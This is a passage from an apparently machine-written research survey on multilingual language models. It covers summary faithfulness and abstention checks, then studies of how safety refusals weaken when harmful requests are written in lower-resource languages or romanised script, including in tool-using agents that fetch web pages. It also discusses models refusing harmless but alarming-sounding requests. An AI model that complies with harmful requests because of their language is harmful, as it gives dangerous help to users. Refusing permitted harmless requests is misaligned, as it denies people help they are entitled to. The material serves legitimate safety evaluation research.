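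The judge's consistency scores don't seem to simply reflect fluency. With both two-step methods, Qwen3.5-2B's Japanese summaries scored 3.68 for consistency, although their fluency scores were 4.12 and 3.53. The judge may still be worse at comparing a Georgian summary with an English article than at comparing two English texts. Ryu and colleagues acknowledge that such judges have biases.

Ryu and colleagues also looked for where in the models invented details arise. Words in the target language become probable only in a model's late layers, and in Qwen3.5-9B the invented details appear at about the same layer. They conclude that translation, summarising and errors emerge together. This is weak evidence about the cause, because correct details may well appear at the same layer, and the analysis doesn't include them for comparison.

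Human checks of such summaries are rarer. For *An Empirical Study of Many-to-Many Summarization with Large Language Models* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2025), evaluators read summaries of 100 documents in various language combinations and found hallucinations in 8% of those by GPT-4 and 17% of those by Llama-2-13B. Further training on human-written summaries brought Llama's output closer to the reference summaries, raising average word overlap from 21.5 to 37.7, but the share with hallucinations also rose, to 23%. Wang, Meng and colleagues suspect that human writers add background that isn't in the document, and that the model learned to do the same. The models are old, and the results don't separate same-language from cross-language pairs.

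### Checking a claim against a source in another language

An entailment check compares meaning instead of wording. The checker splits an answer into single claims and pairs each one with the source passage. A model then decides whether the passage entails the claim, contradicts it or does neither. *Evaluating Multilingual and Code-Switched Alignment in LLMs via Synthetic Natural Language Inference* (2025) uses a prompt of this kind for pairs of texts in one language and pairs that mix languages. A simple faithfulness score is then

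faithfulness = entailed claims ÷ all claims.

The Hungarian claim that Hibs will play Falkirk in the final contradicts the English source sentence about the Scottish Cup semi-finals. A claim that Hibs are the favourites would be neutral, because the source neither supports it nor rules it out, but it would still count as unsupported. The German summary counts as supported. It says "Semi-Finale" where a German would normally write "Halbfinale", but this is a fluency error that doesn't change the meaning.

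The checker can compare the two languages directly or translate one text first. Translating the claims takes little compute because they are short, but the translator may add an error or hide one by correcting it. In Hungarian, "final" is *döntő* and "semi-final" is *elődöntő*, so a translator that misses the prefix can change the verdict. Direct comparison avoids this risk but needs a model that works well in both languages. In *Multilingual Self-Taught Faithfulness Evaluators*, Alfano, Al Marjani and colleagues (2025) found that a model is better at evaluating faithfulness in languages where its general ability is higher.

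An entailment check also covers only what the answer contains, so it misses omissions. The judge in the Czech and Slovak study counted a missing fact as an error. A low score from that judge can therefore mean the text left something out, while a low entailment score means it added or changed something.

### When no document contains the answer

If the documents don't contain the answer, the model should abstain. Thakur, Bonifacio and colleagues (2023), in *Knowing When You Don’t Know*, introduced an early multilingual test of this, NoMIRACL. Native speakers of 18 languages wrote questions and judged whether any of up to ten retrieved passages helped to answer them. The model had to reply either that the answer was present or that it didn't know. For questions with no useful passage,

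hallucination rate = FP ÷ (FP + TN),

where FP counts the replies that an answer is present and TN counts the replies of "I don't know". A second measure, the error rate, is the share of answerable questions for which the model says it doesn't know. Both are necessary, because a model that always abstains has a hallucination rate of 0% and an error rate of 100%.

Llama 2 had a hallucination rate of over 88% on NoMIRACL, but such figures are a poor guide to current models. The term "hallucination rate" is slightly misleading, since the model never writes an answer that could contain a hallucination. The question and passages were always in the same language, so NoMIRACL can't measure the effect of a language mismatch.

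Later tests show that models can also abstain too often. *One ruler to measure them all* (2025) had models search long texts in 26 languages for a planted piece of information. Allowing "None" as an answer sharply lowered performance, presumably because models chose it even when the text contained the information.

*More Capable, Less Faithful* (2026) tested models on solvable and unsolvable maths problems in English, French and Greek. When the prompt warned that a problem might be unsolvable, models with broad multilingual training recognised unsolvable problems about equally often in all three languages. But they wrongly rejected more solvable problems in French and Greek than in English. The test involves no documents, so it is only indirect evidence about grounding.

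Direct tests of abstention with foreign-language documents are scarce. One reason is that XQuAD and MLQA, a similar question set, leave out unanswerable questions, as *Explainable Semantic Text Relations* (2025) points out. WALDO's missing-fact condition doesn't test abstention either, because one of its two articles always contains the answer.

A mismatch could plausibly cause either kind of error. A model that reads the passages poorly might abstain when they contain the answer, or answer from memory because it doesn't notice that they lack it. The direction of the effect is unknown, but researchers could measure both error rates by translating NoMIRACL's passages and keeping its questions in the original language.

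## Refusing harmful requests in languages other than English

The tests so far used harmless questions. A model that refuses a harmful request in English may comply with the same request in another language. Most research on this problem compares requests in English with the same requests written entirely in another language, such as Swahili or Korean, and supplies no documents. These comparisons do not mix languages, but they provide a baseline for judging whether mixing them, for example by adding an English web page to a Swahili request, weakens refusal further.

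### How refusal training might carry over

A model that has only learned to predict text has little tendency to refuse, so developers train it further to do so. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from harmful requests paired with refusals. In preference training, people or other models compare several answers to a request, and the training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. Developers do most of this training in English and a few other higher-resource languages (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026, *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*).

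Refusal training in English could still carry over to other languages if the model represents the meaning of a request similarly in each one. Earlier experiments suggest that refusal depends largely on a single direction in a model's internal activity. If a harmful Korean request shifts the activity in the same direction as an English one, the English training should work for it too. But the training may have tied refusal to English wording, or the Korean request may produce a different pattern of activity. Oppong and colleagues describe the evidence as disputed. Some studies found that preference training in English improved refusals in other languages, but they relied heavily on literal translations and better-resourced languages.

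Studies from 2023 and 2024 found that models refused harmful requests less reliably in lower-resource languages such as Swahili, Bengali and Javanese. Newer results are more complicated.

### Separating the model, the request and the language

The early studies mostly reported the share of harmful requests in each language that received an unsafe answer. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, argue that this figure combines the effects of several causes. To separate them, they use item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates students' ability and questions' difficulty at the same time. They treat the language model as the student, each harmful request as a question, and a safe answer as correct.

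The probability of a safe answer depends on four main parameters:

- θ is the model's general tendency to answer safely.
- β is how hard the request is to handle safely in English.
- γ is how much harder a given language makes requests in general.
- τ is how much harder that language makes this particular request, beyond γ.

There are also two adjustments. δ is how much safer a particular model is in a particular language than in English (negative if it is less safe), and α is how sharply a request separates safer models from less safe ones. The formula is

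P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)]), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x).

For English, δ, γ and τ are zero by definition.

Suppose a model has θ = 1.5 and a request has β = 0.2 and α = 2. In English, the probability of a safe answer is σ(2 × 1.3), or 93%. For Swahili, let δ be −0.3 and γ be 0.3. If the request is no harder than others in Swahili (τ = 0), the probability is σ(2 × [1.2 − 0.5]), or 80%. If τ is 0.9, it falls to σ(2 × [1.2 − 1.4]), or 40%. The unsafe rate would show only the total change of 53 points. In the formula, 13 of those points come from the model and the language, and the other 40 come from something about this request in Swahili, such as a bad translation.

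The answers alone can't separate all the terms. If γ for Swahili and every model's δ for Swahili both rose by 0.2, the predictions would stay the same. "Swahili is hard for all models" and "all models are weak in Swahili" are therefore the same finding, and only the assumptions behind the fit divide it between γ and δ. The paper calls γ "processing difficulty" but doesn't measure comprehension. To separate γ from τ, Zhang and colleagues chose 40 requests whose difficulty seemed to change least between languages and held the τ values for those requests close to zero. They also assumed that most other τ values are small.

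The study used MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful requests, each written in English, Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. It tested 16 commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, many of them small, cheap ones such as GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each model ran at up to four randomness settings, which gave 61 configurations. Each configuration received every request ten times in every language, producing about 1.9 million answers. GPT-5.2 graded the answers from 1 (fully harmful) to 5 (a clear refusal), and a grade of 4 or 5 counted as safe. On a sample of 300 answers, two human raters agreed with its safe-or-unsafe labels 93% and 97% of the time.

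The fitted formula predicts held-out answers quite well. Zhang and colleagues measured this with AUC, the chance that the formula gives a randomly chosen safe answer a higher probability of being safe than a randomly chosen unsafe one (0.5 is guessing). When they held out answers at random, the AUC was 0.94, compared with 0.89 without τ, so the difficulty of particular requests in particular languages matters. When they held out a whole language, it was still 0.875, while the simple baselines reached 0.70 at best. But no baseline used a request's average refusal rate in the remaining languages, which would probably have predicted much of the result.

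### When English is the weakest language

In 22 of the 61 configurations, the unsafe rate was higher in English than in any other language. These were all 16 configurations of Grok, all four of DeepSeek and two of the five of Claude. Most models appear at several settings, so the 22 configurations cover about six of the 16 models.

The difference is large for Grok. Its unsafe rate, averaged over configurations, was 22.0% in English, 15.4% in Javanese, 14.7% in Swahili and 12.3% in Bengali. Without step-by-step reasoning, the rate was 35.4% in English and 18.8% in Bengali. With reasoning, the rates were 10.0% and 6.8%. Zhang and colleagues read 300 pairs of answers from configurations that did worst in English and found detailed compliance in English alongside short refusals in the lower-resource language.

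The evidence for DeepSeek is much weaker. Its overall unsafe rate was about 3%, or nine or ten of the 315 requests, so a few requests can change which language ranks last. Using a different LLM judge raised or lowered that rate by about 0.8 percentage points.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on part of another dataset, XSafety, where 22 of 53 configurations did worst in English, the same number as before. They take this as confirmation, but eight Grok configurations no longer showed the pattern and eight GPT ones now did. In the MultiJail test, GPT models had often been weakest in Swahili or Javanese. A model's weakest language can therefore depend on which requests the test contains.

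The cause of the reversal is unknown. The MultiJail requests were originally in English, and the originals may elicit harmful answers better than the translations do. Zhang and colleagues doubt this, partly because the reversal also appears in XSafety, but those requests were originally in English too. Their stronger objection is that all the models received the same requests, so the wording alone can't explain why Grok did worst in English and GPT did not. Developers may have balanced helpfulness and caution differently.

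In these results, refusal did not consistently weaken as the amount of training text fell. But models' answers to the same request varied more between attempts in lower-resource languages, so testing a request only once is more likely to miss an unsafe answer.

### Understanding without refusal in African languages

Zhang and colleagues tested only commercial models, while Oppong and colleagues studied small open models (7 to 8 billion parameters) in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful requests, then rewrote them to fit local culture and ways of speaking.

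The researchers recorded each model's internal activity at the last token of every request. The English refusal direction, r(en), is the average activity for harmful English requests minus the average for safe ones. They calculated the same difference, r(L), for each African language, and measured how much of the English direction it contained:

retained share = 100 × [r(en) · r(L)] ÷ [r(en) · r(en)].

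Real activity vectors contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If r(en) is (4, 0) and r(L) is (1, 2), the retained share is 100 × 4 ÷ 16, or 25%. The model distinguishes harmful from safe requests in the second language, but mostly along a different direction than in English.

Across three models and four languages, the retained share for literal translations was below 10% in 11 of the 12 combinations and negative in six. The exception was Llama in Swahili, at 27%. Native speakers also found that Llama refused comparatively well in Swahili, which suggests that the internal measure is related to behaviour.

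Mistral's retained share in Swahili was −7%. In one example, it complied with a harmful request and answered in coherent, grammatical Swahili, so poor comprehension can't explain the missing refusal.

That example isn't typical of the whole study. The models often repeated themselves, copied the request or changed language, and some produced corrupted Amharic script. Where comprehension is this poor, a low retained share may only mean that the model didn't understand the request.

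Oppong and colleagues also found that literal and localised requests produced almost the same direction within each language, with a cosine similarity of 0.95 to 0.996 (1 means identical). They take this as a sign that models grasp the harmful concepts but don't connect them to refusal. However, both directions are measured from the same average for safe requests, so any general difference between the safe and harmful sets, such as topic or sentence length, would make the directions similar even if the model understood neither kind of harmful request.

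As a check on behaviour, the probability that a model would begin its reply with a standard refusal phrase was also calculated, and it averaged about 1%. There is no English figure for comparison, and a model that refuses with different wording would also score low.

The study is observational, so it can't show that a weak English signal causes the failures. These models also had no explicit safety training in African languages. The results are evidence that safety training in English doesn't carry over reliably by itself in models of this size, but larger models may behave differently.

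### Shared safety pathways

In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) looked for "safety pathways", groups of linked neurons that contribute to refusal, in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. To test for causation, they changed the models' internal activity and observed the effects.

For each language, the neurons in every layer were ranked by how much they contributed to refusals of 802 harmful requests. The top 3% were kept, except for neurons that ranked equally high on ordinary requests. To form the language's pathway, neurons in neighbouring layers were linked if they were active together mainly on harmful requests, or if changing one clearly changed the other. The shared pathway is the part of a language's pathway that also belongs to the English one.

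To test these pathways, they replaced the neurons' activity with its average on harmless requests. On AdvBench-x, a translated set of harmful requests, this raised Llama's average rate of unsafe responses in the non-English languages from 31% to 60%. Replacing only the part shared with English raised the rate to 53%, while the same change to an equal number of random connections left it at 31 to 34%. Refusal in these languages therefore depends partly on components that the model also uses to refuse in English.

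To fix this, they train only the parameters associated with the English pathway, which make up less than 1% of the model. The training data are harmful requests paired with safe answers, in English and in translation. The table shows unsafe rates before and after this training.

| Language | Llama, AdvBench-x | Llama, MultiJail | Gemma, MultiJail |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.5% → 0.6% | 14.6% → 1.3% | 2.5% → 1.3% |
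| Chinese | 12.5% → 0.4% | 20.3% → 3.2% | 9.5% → 1.6% |
| Korean | 19.2% → 0.6% | 52.4% → 2.0% | 14.6% → 1.6% |
| Bengali | 40.1% → 2.1% | 49.5% → 10.8% | 20.3% → 4.1% |
| Swahili | 48.6% → 1.4% | 37.8% → 5.7% | 14.6% → 2.9% |

Before training, both models were safest in English, but Grok was not. Among the other languages, the amount of training text available doesn't predict in which the models are safer. On MultiJail, Llama did worse in Korean than in Swahili, although far more Korean text is available. On AdvBench-x, it did much worse in Swahili than in Korean.

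Two further experiments with Gemma show that refusal can carry over between languages. In the first, training on English examples alone cut the average unsafe rate on MultiJail from 12.3% to 3.9%, and adding the other languages lowered it to 2.3%. In the second, Miao and colleagues left one language at a time out of the training data and tested the model on it. Across the five languages tested this way, the average unsafe rate fell from 10.1% to 3.9%. Bengali had the highest rate after training, at 7.3%, down from 13.0%.

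The choice of pathway may matter less than Miao and colleagues suggest. They conclude that success depends on which parameters they train, not how many. The Gemma results support this, since training an equally small random set of connections lowered the MultiJail rate only from 10.9% to 9.6%, while training the safety pathway lowered it to 2.5%. For Llama, however, training the random set lowered the rate from 31.9% to 9.0%, compared with 5.0% for the safety pathway. Most of Llama's improvement therefore came from the training examples, not the choice of parameters.

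Small differences in these results deserve little weight because the baselines vary between tables. The unmodified Gemma model has an unsafe rate of 20.3% for Bengali in one MultiJail table and 13.0% in another, and the baselines for Qwen3-8B vary even more.

A model can also get a low unsafe rate by refusing too much. Miao and colleagues checked for this with XSTest, an English set of harmless requests that sound dangerous. Refusals fell from 0.8% to 0.4% for Gemma and from 6.4% to 4.0% for Llama, but rose from 1.6% to 5.6% for Qwen3-8B. On multilingual exam questions, all three models refused less than 1% of the time.

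The most likely problem is that the model will refuse harmless requests that sound alarming when they are written in Bengali or Swahili, where the training changed refusals most. For example, a Swahili speaker who asks how to store a poison safely could now get a refusal. Neither test would detect this, because XSTest doesn't cover those languages and exam questions seldom sound dangerous.

### Why a refusal fails

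A model may fail to refuse a Swahili request because it doesn't understand the request, because it understands but the request doesn't trigger refusal, or because the translation changed what the request asks for.

Poor comprehension is more likely to make a model look safe than unsafe, because a confused answer gives little help, while a detailed harmful one requires understanding the request. Zhang and colleagues checked whether this explained Grok's better results outside English. An LLM found signs of incomprehension in about 2% of the answers in Javanese, Swahili and Bengali, and excluding those answers raised the unsafe rates by less than one point. The check catches only obvious cases, such as answers stating that the model can't read the language, and would miss a model that refused because it recognised only one alarming word.

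The evidence that models understand a request but don't refuse it is strongest for small open models. Mistral's Swahili answer is a direct example, and the masking experiment shows that languages share some of the mechanism for refusal. Llama also probably understood most of the Swahili requests before it was trained on refusal examples, since that training changed less than 1% of its parameters and is unlikely to have taught it much Swahili. But it might instead have learned to refuse almost anything unusual in Swahili, and only an over-refusal test in that language could rule this out.

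Translation errors affect the results for individual requests more than the average. In Bengali, a MultiJail request about stealing a car became a question about warming one up. Answering that question isn't a failure to refuse a harmful request, but the judge graded only 43% of the answers as safe. Native speakers rated 945 translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali and found noticeable problems in 11% of them. Six of the 50 largest values of τ came from severely mistranslated requests, while about two would be expected by chance.

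Zhang and colleagues estimate that translation quality explains only about 1% of the variation in τ. The true share may be higher, because they relied mainly on automatic quality scores that agree only weakly with native speakers. The native speakers also didn't rate Javanese or Swahili, the languages with the largest shares of unusually hard requests (44% and 34%, compared with 17 to 27% in the others). Still, translation is unlikely to be the main cause. Nawal and colleagues reached a similar result for Igbo, where most of the gap remained after they removed doubtful translations.

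A harmful request can also lose some of its force in a good translation. Native speakers examined 30 well-translated requests with extreme τ values and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. Some of the 12 mentioned American institutions such as the FBI, and others sounded less threatening in translation.

Some test requests weren't clearly harmful. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 English originals as harmless or mostly harmless, including a question about how to prevent credit card fraud. A model that refuses such a question is scored as safe, even though the refusal is unhelpful.

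None of these explanations accounts for Grok, which refused least in English, the language of the original requests and presumably its strongest language. Its versions without reasoning had the lowest general safety scores in the study, with an average θ of −0.36, compared with 0.92 across all configurations. Weak refusal in English is a problem with the safety training itself, so translating more of the same training data would not fix it.

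### What developers report

The main public evidence on the newest models comes from developers' own safety reports, but their headline results tend to combine languages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two configurations of one model with different safeguards. In tests, Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests about sensitive topics, but it responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. It handled harmful requests better when given the safety instructions in the system prompt of Anthropic's chat service. The card's summary doesn't divide these results by language, and its section on multilingual performance reports GMMLU and MILU, which test knowledge rather than refusal. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews its system card.

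Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* reports multilingual safety separately. In an automated test across "multiple languages", the model's result differed from Gemini 3.0 Pro's by less than 0.2 percentage points. The card doesn't name the languages or give the rate itself, and because it combines the languages into one figure, an improvement in one language could hide a decline in another.

An overall unsafe rate can hide a much higher rate in one language. If 90% of the test requests are in English with an unsafe rate of 2%, and 10% are in Swahili with a rate of 20%, the overall rate is only 3.8%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that a lack of observed failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish reliability across settings. Governments have begun to work on better methods for testing across languages, for example in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement,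 Evaluation and Science's *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (2025). To show whether a model is both safe and useful in Swahili, a developer would have to publish the model's refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests in that language.

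## Refusing when the request, the retrieved page and the answer differ in language

A model that can fetch web pages can refuse a harmful request either before fetching anything or after reading the page. In the most direct test yet of whether a language mismatch weakens refusal, Nawal and colleagues measured refusal at both points while changing the language of the request, the page and the answer one at a time.

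Fetching a page can weaken refusal even when the request, page and answer are all in English. In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) collected 1,405 web pages about 320 harmful behaviours, and GPT-4 rated each page from 1 (opposes the behaviour) to 5 (directly helps with it). Even pages that opposed the behaviour raised harmful compliance by an average of 25% compared with no page. Answers were also more harmful when the model fetched the page as part of the harmful request, averaging 2.66 on a five-point scale of harmfulness, than when it had already fetched the page in an earlier, harmless turn, where they averaged 2.44.

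### Two decisions and three languages

The multilingual study uses 296 of these pages, all rated 5, each paired with one harmful behaviour. The user gives the model a page's address and asks for something harmful based on the page. An English system prompt describes a tool for fetching pages and instructs the model to consider whether a request is appropriate and safe before using the tool. If the model calls the tool, it receives a saved copy of the page and writes an answer. Because the page is fixed, differences in search quality can't affect the results.

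Tool admission is the model's decision to call the tool, which lets the request into the next stage. The researchers count these calls directly. GPT-4o then scores each final answer from 1 to 5, and a score of 3 or more counts as harmful. For each combination of languages,

admission rate = P(c = 1)

harm rate = P(h = 1 | c = 1, s = 1),

where c = 1 if the model calls the tool, h = 1 if the answer is harmful, and s = 1 if the answer has a usable score. The harm rate therefore covers only the requests that the model admitted. This leaves out little harm, because only 2.0% of the responses without a tool call were harmful.

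Of the ten models, four are small and open (3 to 14 billion parameters), two are medium-sized and open (27 and 31 billion), and four are commercial (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5). The languages are English, Chinese, Hindi and four lower-resource languages (Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole).

### More harmful requests get through outside English

In the first experiment, only the request changed language, and the page stayed in English. The average admission rate rose from 46.9% for English requests to 67.4% for requests in the other six languages. Every model's average rose, although Claude Sonnet 4 fetched pages slightly less often for Chinese and Hindi requests than for English ones.

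| Models | Admission: English | Chinese and Hindi | Lower-resource | Harm: English | Chinese and Hindi | Lower-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 61.7% | 75.6% | 92.1% | 64.3% | 58.4% | 52.7% |
| Medium | 33.1% | 41.0% | 39.9% | 56.0% | 64.2% | 62.8% |
| Commercial | 39.1% | 43.7% | 70.9% | 46.5% | 67.2% | 60.7% |

Copyright requests affect these averages because they make up 80 of the 296 behaviours and the models admitted 88% of them even in English, which left little room for an increase. Without them, the group averages imply a rise from about 32% to 56% across the ten models. For the commercial models, the admission rate then rises by less than two points in Chinese and Hindi, from 24.9% to 26.6%, but still more than doubles in the lower-resource languages, to 60.2%.

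The harm rates are harder to compare because they cover different requests. A model that declined the worst requests in English but admitted them in Igbo would have a higher harm rate in Igbo, even if it treated each admitted request the same way in both languages. Nawal and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only the behaviours each model had admitted in English. The commercial models' harm rate still rose, from 45.2% in English to between 66.0% and 83.9% in the other languages. The small models' rate fell from 68.9% to between 52.5% and 67.4%.

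With Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, multiplying the admission rate by the harm rate gives the approximate share of all requests that end in a harmful answer.

| Request language | Admission rate | Harm rate | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 21.3% | 44.4% | 9.5% |
| Chinese | 23.6% | 75.7% | 17.9% |
| Hindi | 24.7% | 63.0% | 15.6% |
| Swahili | 44.9% | 64.7% | 29.1% |
| Lao | 57.1% | 51.5% | 29.4% |
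| Haitian Creole | 73.6% | 36.9% | 27.2% |
| Igbo | 77.4% | 79.9% | 61.8% |

In Chinese, Haiku fetched pages about as often as in English but gave harmful answers much more often once it had them. In Haitian Creole, it fetched pages for over three times as many requests as in English, but a smaller share of its answers were harmful. In Igbo, both rates were higher than in English, so about 62% of requests ended in a harmful answer. A test of only fetching or only answering would miss most of the problem in either Chinese or Haitian Creole.

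The product approximates the paper's measure, retrieval-mediated harmful yield, which is the share of requests with both a tool call and a harmful answer, excluding calls whose answers have no usable score. The two measures are almost identical for Haiku because nearly every answer has a score. They differ widely for Llama-3.1-8B, which called the tool for about 208 English requests but produced only 60 scored answers. Its product is 44.5%, but its yield works out at about 26%. Across the four commercial models, average yield rose from 17.7% in English to between 28.2% and 55.3% in the other languages.

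### Why models admit more requests

The researchers tested one possible explanation, that a non-English request makes a model more likely to use whatever tool it has, by replacing each harmful request with a harmless one to summarise the same page. The commercial models fetched the page for about 95% of harmless requests in both English and Igbo, but for harmful requests the rate rose from 39.1% in English to 73.3% in Igbo. The gap between harmless and harmful requests therefore shrank from 56.5 to 22.0 points. For the small models it shrank from 35.5 to 1.4 points, so they barely distinguished the two in Igbo.

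This control doesn't completely rule out a general tendency to call tools, since a rate of 95% has little room to rise. But the small models fetched pages slightly less often for harmless requests in Igbo than in English, the opposite of what such a tendency would produce. Whatever the cause, the models became worse at recognizing which requests to refuse.

Supplying an address doesn't explain the rise either. In another run, the four commercial models received only the harmful request and an instruction to consult the web, with no address. They called the tool for 14.9% of English requests and for 23.9 to 57.9% of requests in the other languages. Some of the addresses they chose led to safety advice or general pages. Counting only calls that pursued the harmful task, the rates were 14.8% for English and 22.2 to 46.0% for the other languages. Almost all the English calls were for copyright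 requests, and the English rate was only 1.6% when those requests were excluded. This run measured only whether a request entered the retrieval stage, so it doesn't show how many harmful answers would have followed.

Translating the system prompt and the tool's description into Hindi made the models less selective. This is evidence against a third possible explanation, that the models handle Hindi requests badly because their instructions are in English. Translating the interface raised the commercial models' admission of harmful requests by a further 5.8 percentage points in Chinese, 11.2 in Hindi and Swahili, and 12.1 in Igbo. The comparison seems to cover only some of the requests, since admission in Hindi with the English interface was 26.7% here and 43.4% in the main experiment.

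A model decides whether to fetch a page before it sees the page, so the page's language can't influence that decision. The only mismatch at this stage is between the request and the English interface, and the models admitted more requests when it was removed. The rise in admissions therefore seems to come from the request's language, as in the tests of refusal without retrieval, rather than from a mismatch.

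The alphabet doesn't explain it either. Writing the Hindi and Chinese requests in Latin letters raised the commercial models' admission rate by 26 points for Hindi and 31 for Chinese. For Haiku in Chinese, it rose from 23.6% to 81.0%. An unfamiliar spelling of a well-known language can weaken the first decision about as much as a lower-resource language does. The spelling may also have made the requests harder to understand, since Chinese in Latin letters is often ambiguous.

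Poor comprehension explains only part of the effect. In a separate test without tools, the models summarised each request in English and said whether it was harmful. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly described 99% of the Lao requests and labelled 73% of them harmful, but it had called the tool for every Lao request in the main experiment. The small models correctly described 99% of the English requests but only 10% of the Igbo ones.

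Translating the requests back into English before giving them to the model removed much of the rise in admission rate for the lower-resource languages. The commercial models' rate fell from 73.3% to 50.0% for requests that had been in Igbo, and from 55.0% to 42.7% for Swahili. For Chinese it rose slightly, from 44.0% to 45.6%. All three back-translated rates were still above the 39.1% for the original English requests, possibly because two rounds of translation had softened the wording.

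### Changing the page and the answer

The second experiment kept the request in English and translated only the page, into Chinese, Hindi, Igbo or Swahili. This is the study's clearest case of mismatched context, and harm did not rise consistently. The average harm rate fell by 0.9 points for the small models and 3.1 points for the commercial ones. The medium-sized models had different limits on page and answer length in the two conditions, so their results don't isolate the effect of the page's language.

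Although the average changed little, the commercial models responded differently when the pages were translated. They refused in 49.1% of cases with English pages and 43.2% with translated ones, but in another 9.0% of cases with translated pages they declined because of the language, for example by saying that they couldn't read the page reliably. These replies help explain why fewer refusals didn't lead to more harm, though a model that read the foreign page more confidently might not give them.

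For the small models, the direction of the change depends on how the results are averaged. Giving each model equal weight produces the 0.9-point fall, while pooling all their answers produces a rise from 68.9% to 74.0%. The two differ because some models contributed many more scored answers than others. This is better evidence that there is no consistent rise than that there is no effect.

At least 82.7% of the answers, on average, stayed in English when only the page's language changed. In the third experiment, the researchers therefore used the system prompt to tell the models to answer in either English or the page's language. The request stayed in English and the page stayed in translation. The table covers only requests for which a model called the tool and received a usable score under both instructions.

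| Models | Language of page | Harm: answer in English | Harm: answer in page's language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | Chinese or Hindi | 51.9% | 64.2% |
| Commercial | Igbo or Swahili | 48.5% | 49.9% |
| Medium | Chinese or Hindi | 53.8% | 66.3% |
| Medium | Igbo or Swahili | 60.0% | 59.2% |
| Small | Chinese or Hindi | 81.4% | 79.6% |
| Small | Igbo or Swahili | 78.6% | 65.4% |

For the commercial models, harm rose from 50.3% to 57.4% across the four languages, with nearly all of the increase in Chinese and Hindi. The average changed little in Igbo and Swahili because a 21.7-point fall for GPT-4.1 in Swahili offset increases in the other three models. Most of the rise for the medium-sized models came from Qwen-3.5-27B in Chinese. The response language also mattered most in the ordinary tasks that Zhan and colleagues tested, though there it affected answer quality.

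A drop in refusals accounts for only part of the 7.1-point rise in harmful answers from the commercial models. Among the 1,448 pairs of answers, 183 changed from non-harmful to harmful and 80 changed the other way, a net increase of 103. The drop in refusals accounts for 36 of the 103. Another 36 come from cases in which a model cited language difficulties when told to answer in English but gave harmful help when told to answer in the page's language.

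The language instruction also affected which requests the models accepted, because they saw it before deciding whether to fetch the page. The commercial models produced 1,914 scored answers when told to use English and 1,602 when told to use the page's language. Of these, 43.5% and 57.4% were harmful, or about 830 and 920 answers. As a share of all requests sent, harmful answers rose by only about two points, from roughly 18% to 19%. Requiring a Chinese or Hindi answer made harmful help more likely once a model had the page, but fewer requests reached that stage.

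Both arms of this experiment mix languages. With a Chinese page, it compares (en, zh, en) with (en, zh, zh), and no experiment in the study tests (zh, zh, zh). The results therefore show that the response language matters, but not whether an English speaker with a Chinese page gets a less safe answer than a Chinese speaker would.

### Refusals, deflections and failed answers

A low harm rate can mean that a model refuses well or that it can't do the task. GPT-4o gives a non-harmful score in both cases. To separate them, Nawal and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini read non-harmful answers and sort them into four groups:

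- **Refusal:** the model rejects the harmful task or offers a safe alternative.
- **Language deflection:** the model declines because of the language of the page or the answer.
- **Realization failure:** the answer is generic, misunderstands the task or makes no sense.
- **Harm-like:** the answer contains some harmful help that the first judge missed or scored leniently.

In the response-language experiment, results depended heavily on the type of model. When the models had to answer in Igbo, refusals made up 81.3% of the commercial models' non-harmful answers but only 8.9% of the small models'. Of the small models' non-harmful answers in Igbo, 69.6% were failures and 19.3% were deflections. Even in Chinese and Hindi, only 40.0% of the small models' non-harmful answers were refusals, while 51.5% were deflections or failures. Some generic answers may be deliberate attempts to withhold help,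 and not counting them as failures reduces the 51.5% to 34.5%.

The same method explains why the small models seemed safer when the request was in a lower-resource language. The table gives estimated shares of all scored answers in the request-language experiment, and the remaining 2% or so were harm-like. The experiment has no separate figure for deflections.

| Models and request language | Harmful | Refused | Failed |
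|---|---|---|---|
| Small, English | 64.3% | 25.7% | 8.2% |
| Small, lower-resource | 52.7% | 24.1% | 22.0% |
| Commercial, English | 46.5% | 47.9% | 3.2% |
| Commercial, lower-resource | 60.7% | 32.4% | 5.1% |

From English to the lower-resource languages, the small models' harm rate fell by 11.6 points, but they didn't refuse more often. Their failures rose by 13.8 points. Among answers that were either harmful or refusals, the small models' share of refusals was nearly the same, at 29% in English and 31% in the lower-resource languages, while the commercial models' share fell from 51% to 35%.

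The comprehension test supports this reading. Excluding copyright requests, the small models' harm rate in the lower-resource languages was 71.0% on requests they had understood, slightly above the 67.9% for the same requests in English. On requests they had not understood, it was 53.7%, compared with 63.8% in English. The English page contained harmful instructions that the models could repeat, which may explain why they still gave harmful answers to over half of the requests they had not understood. The test and the main answers come from separate runs, so the link between comprehension and harm rate is a correlation.

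Small models therefore look safer in Igbo or Lao partly because they are less capable. If a developer improved a model's Igbo without improving refusal, its harm rate would probably rise. The less capable models would also be of little use to someone with a harmless question. *AfriGuard* (2026), a project on safety in African languages, labels safety and linguistic quality separately to avoid confusing the two. It has a category for answers that handle the risk well but are incoherent or in the wrong language.

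### Labels, translations and older models

The admission results are the most reliable because they need no judge. But they depend on translation, since a translation that weakens the harmful intent would make a request look more acceptable. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted only 74.0% of the Igbo translations under a strict check of meaning and intent, though most of the Igbo gap remained without the doubtful ones.

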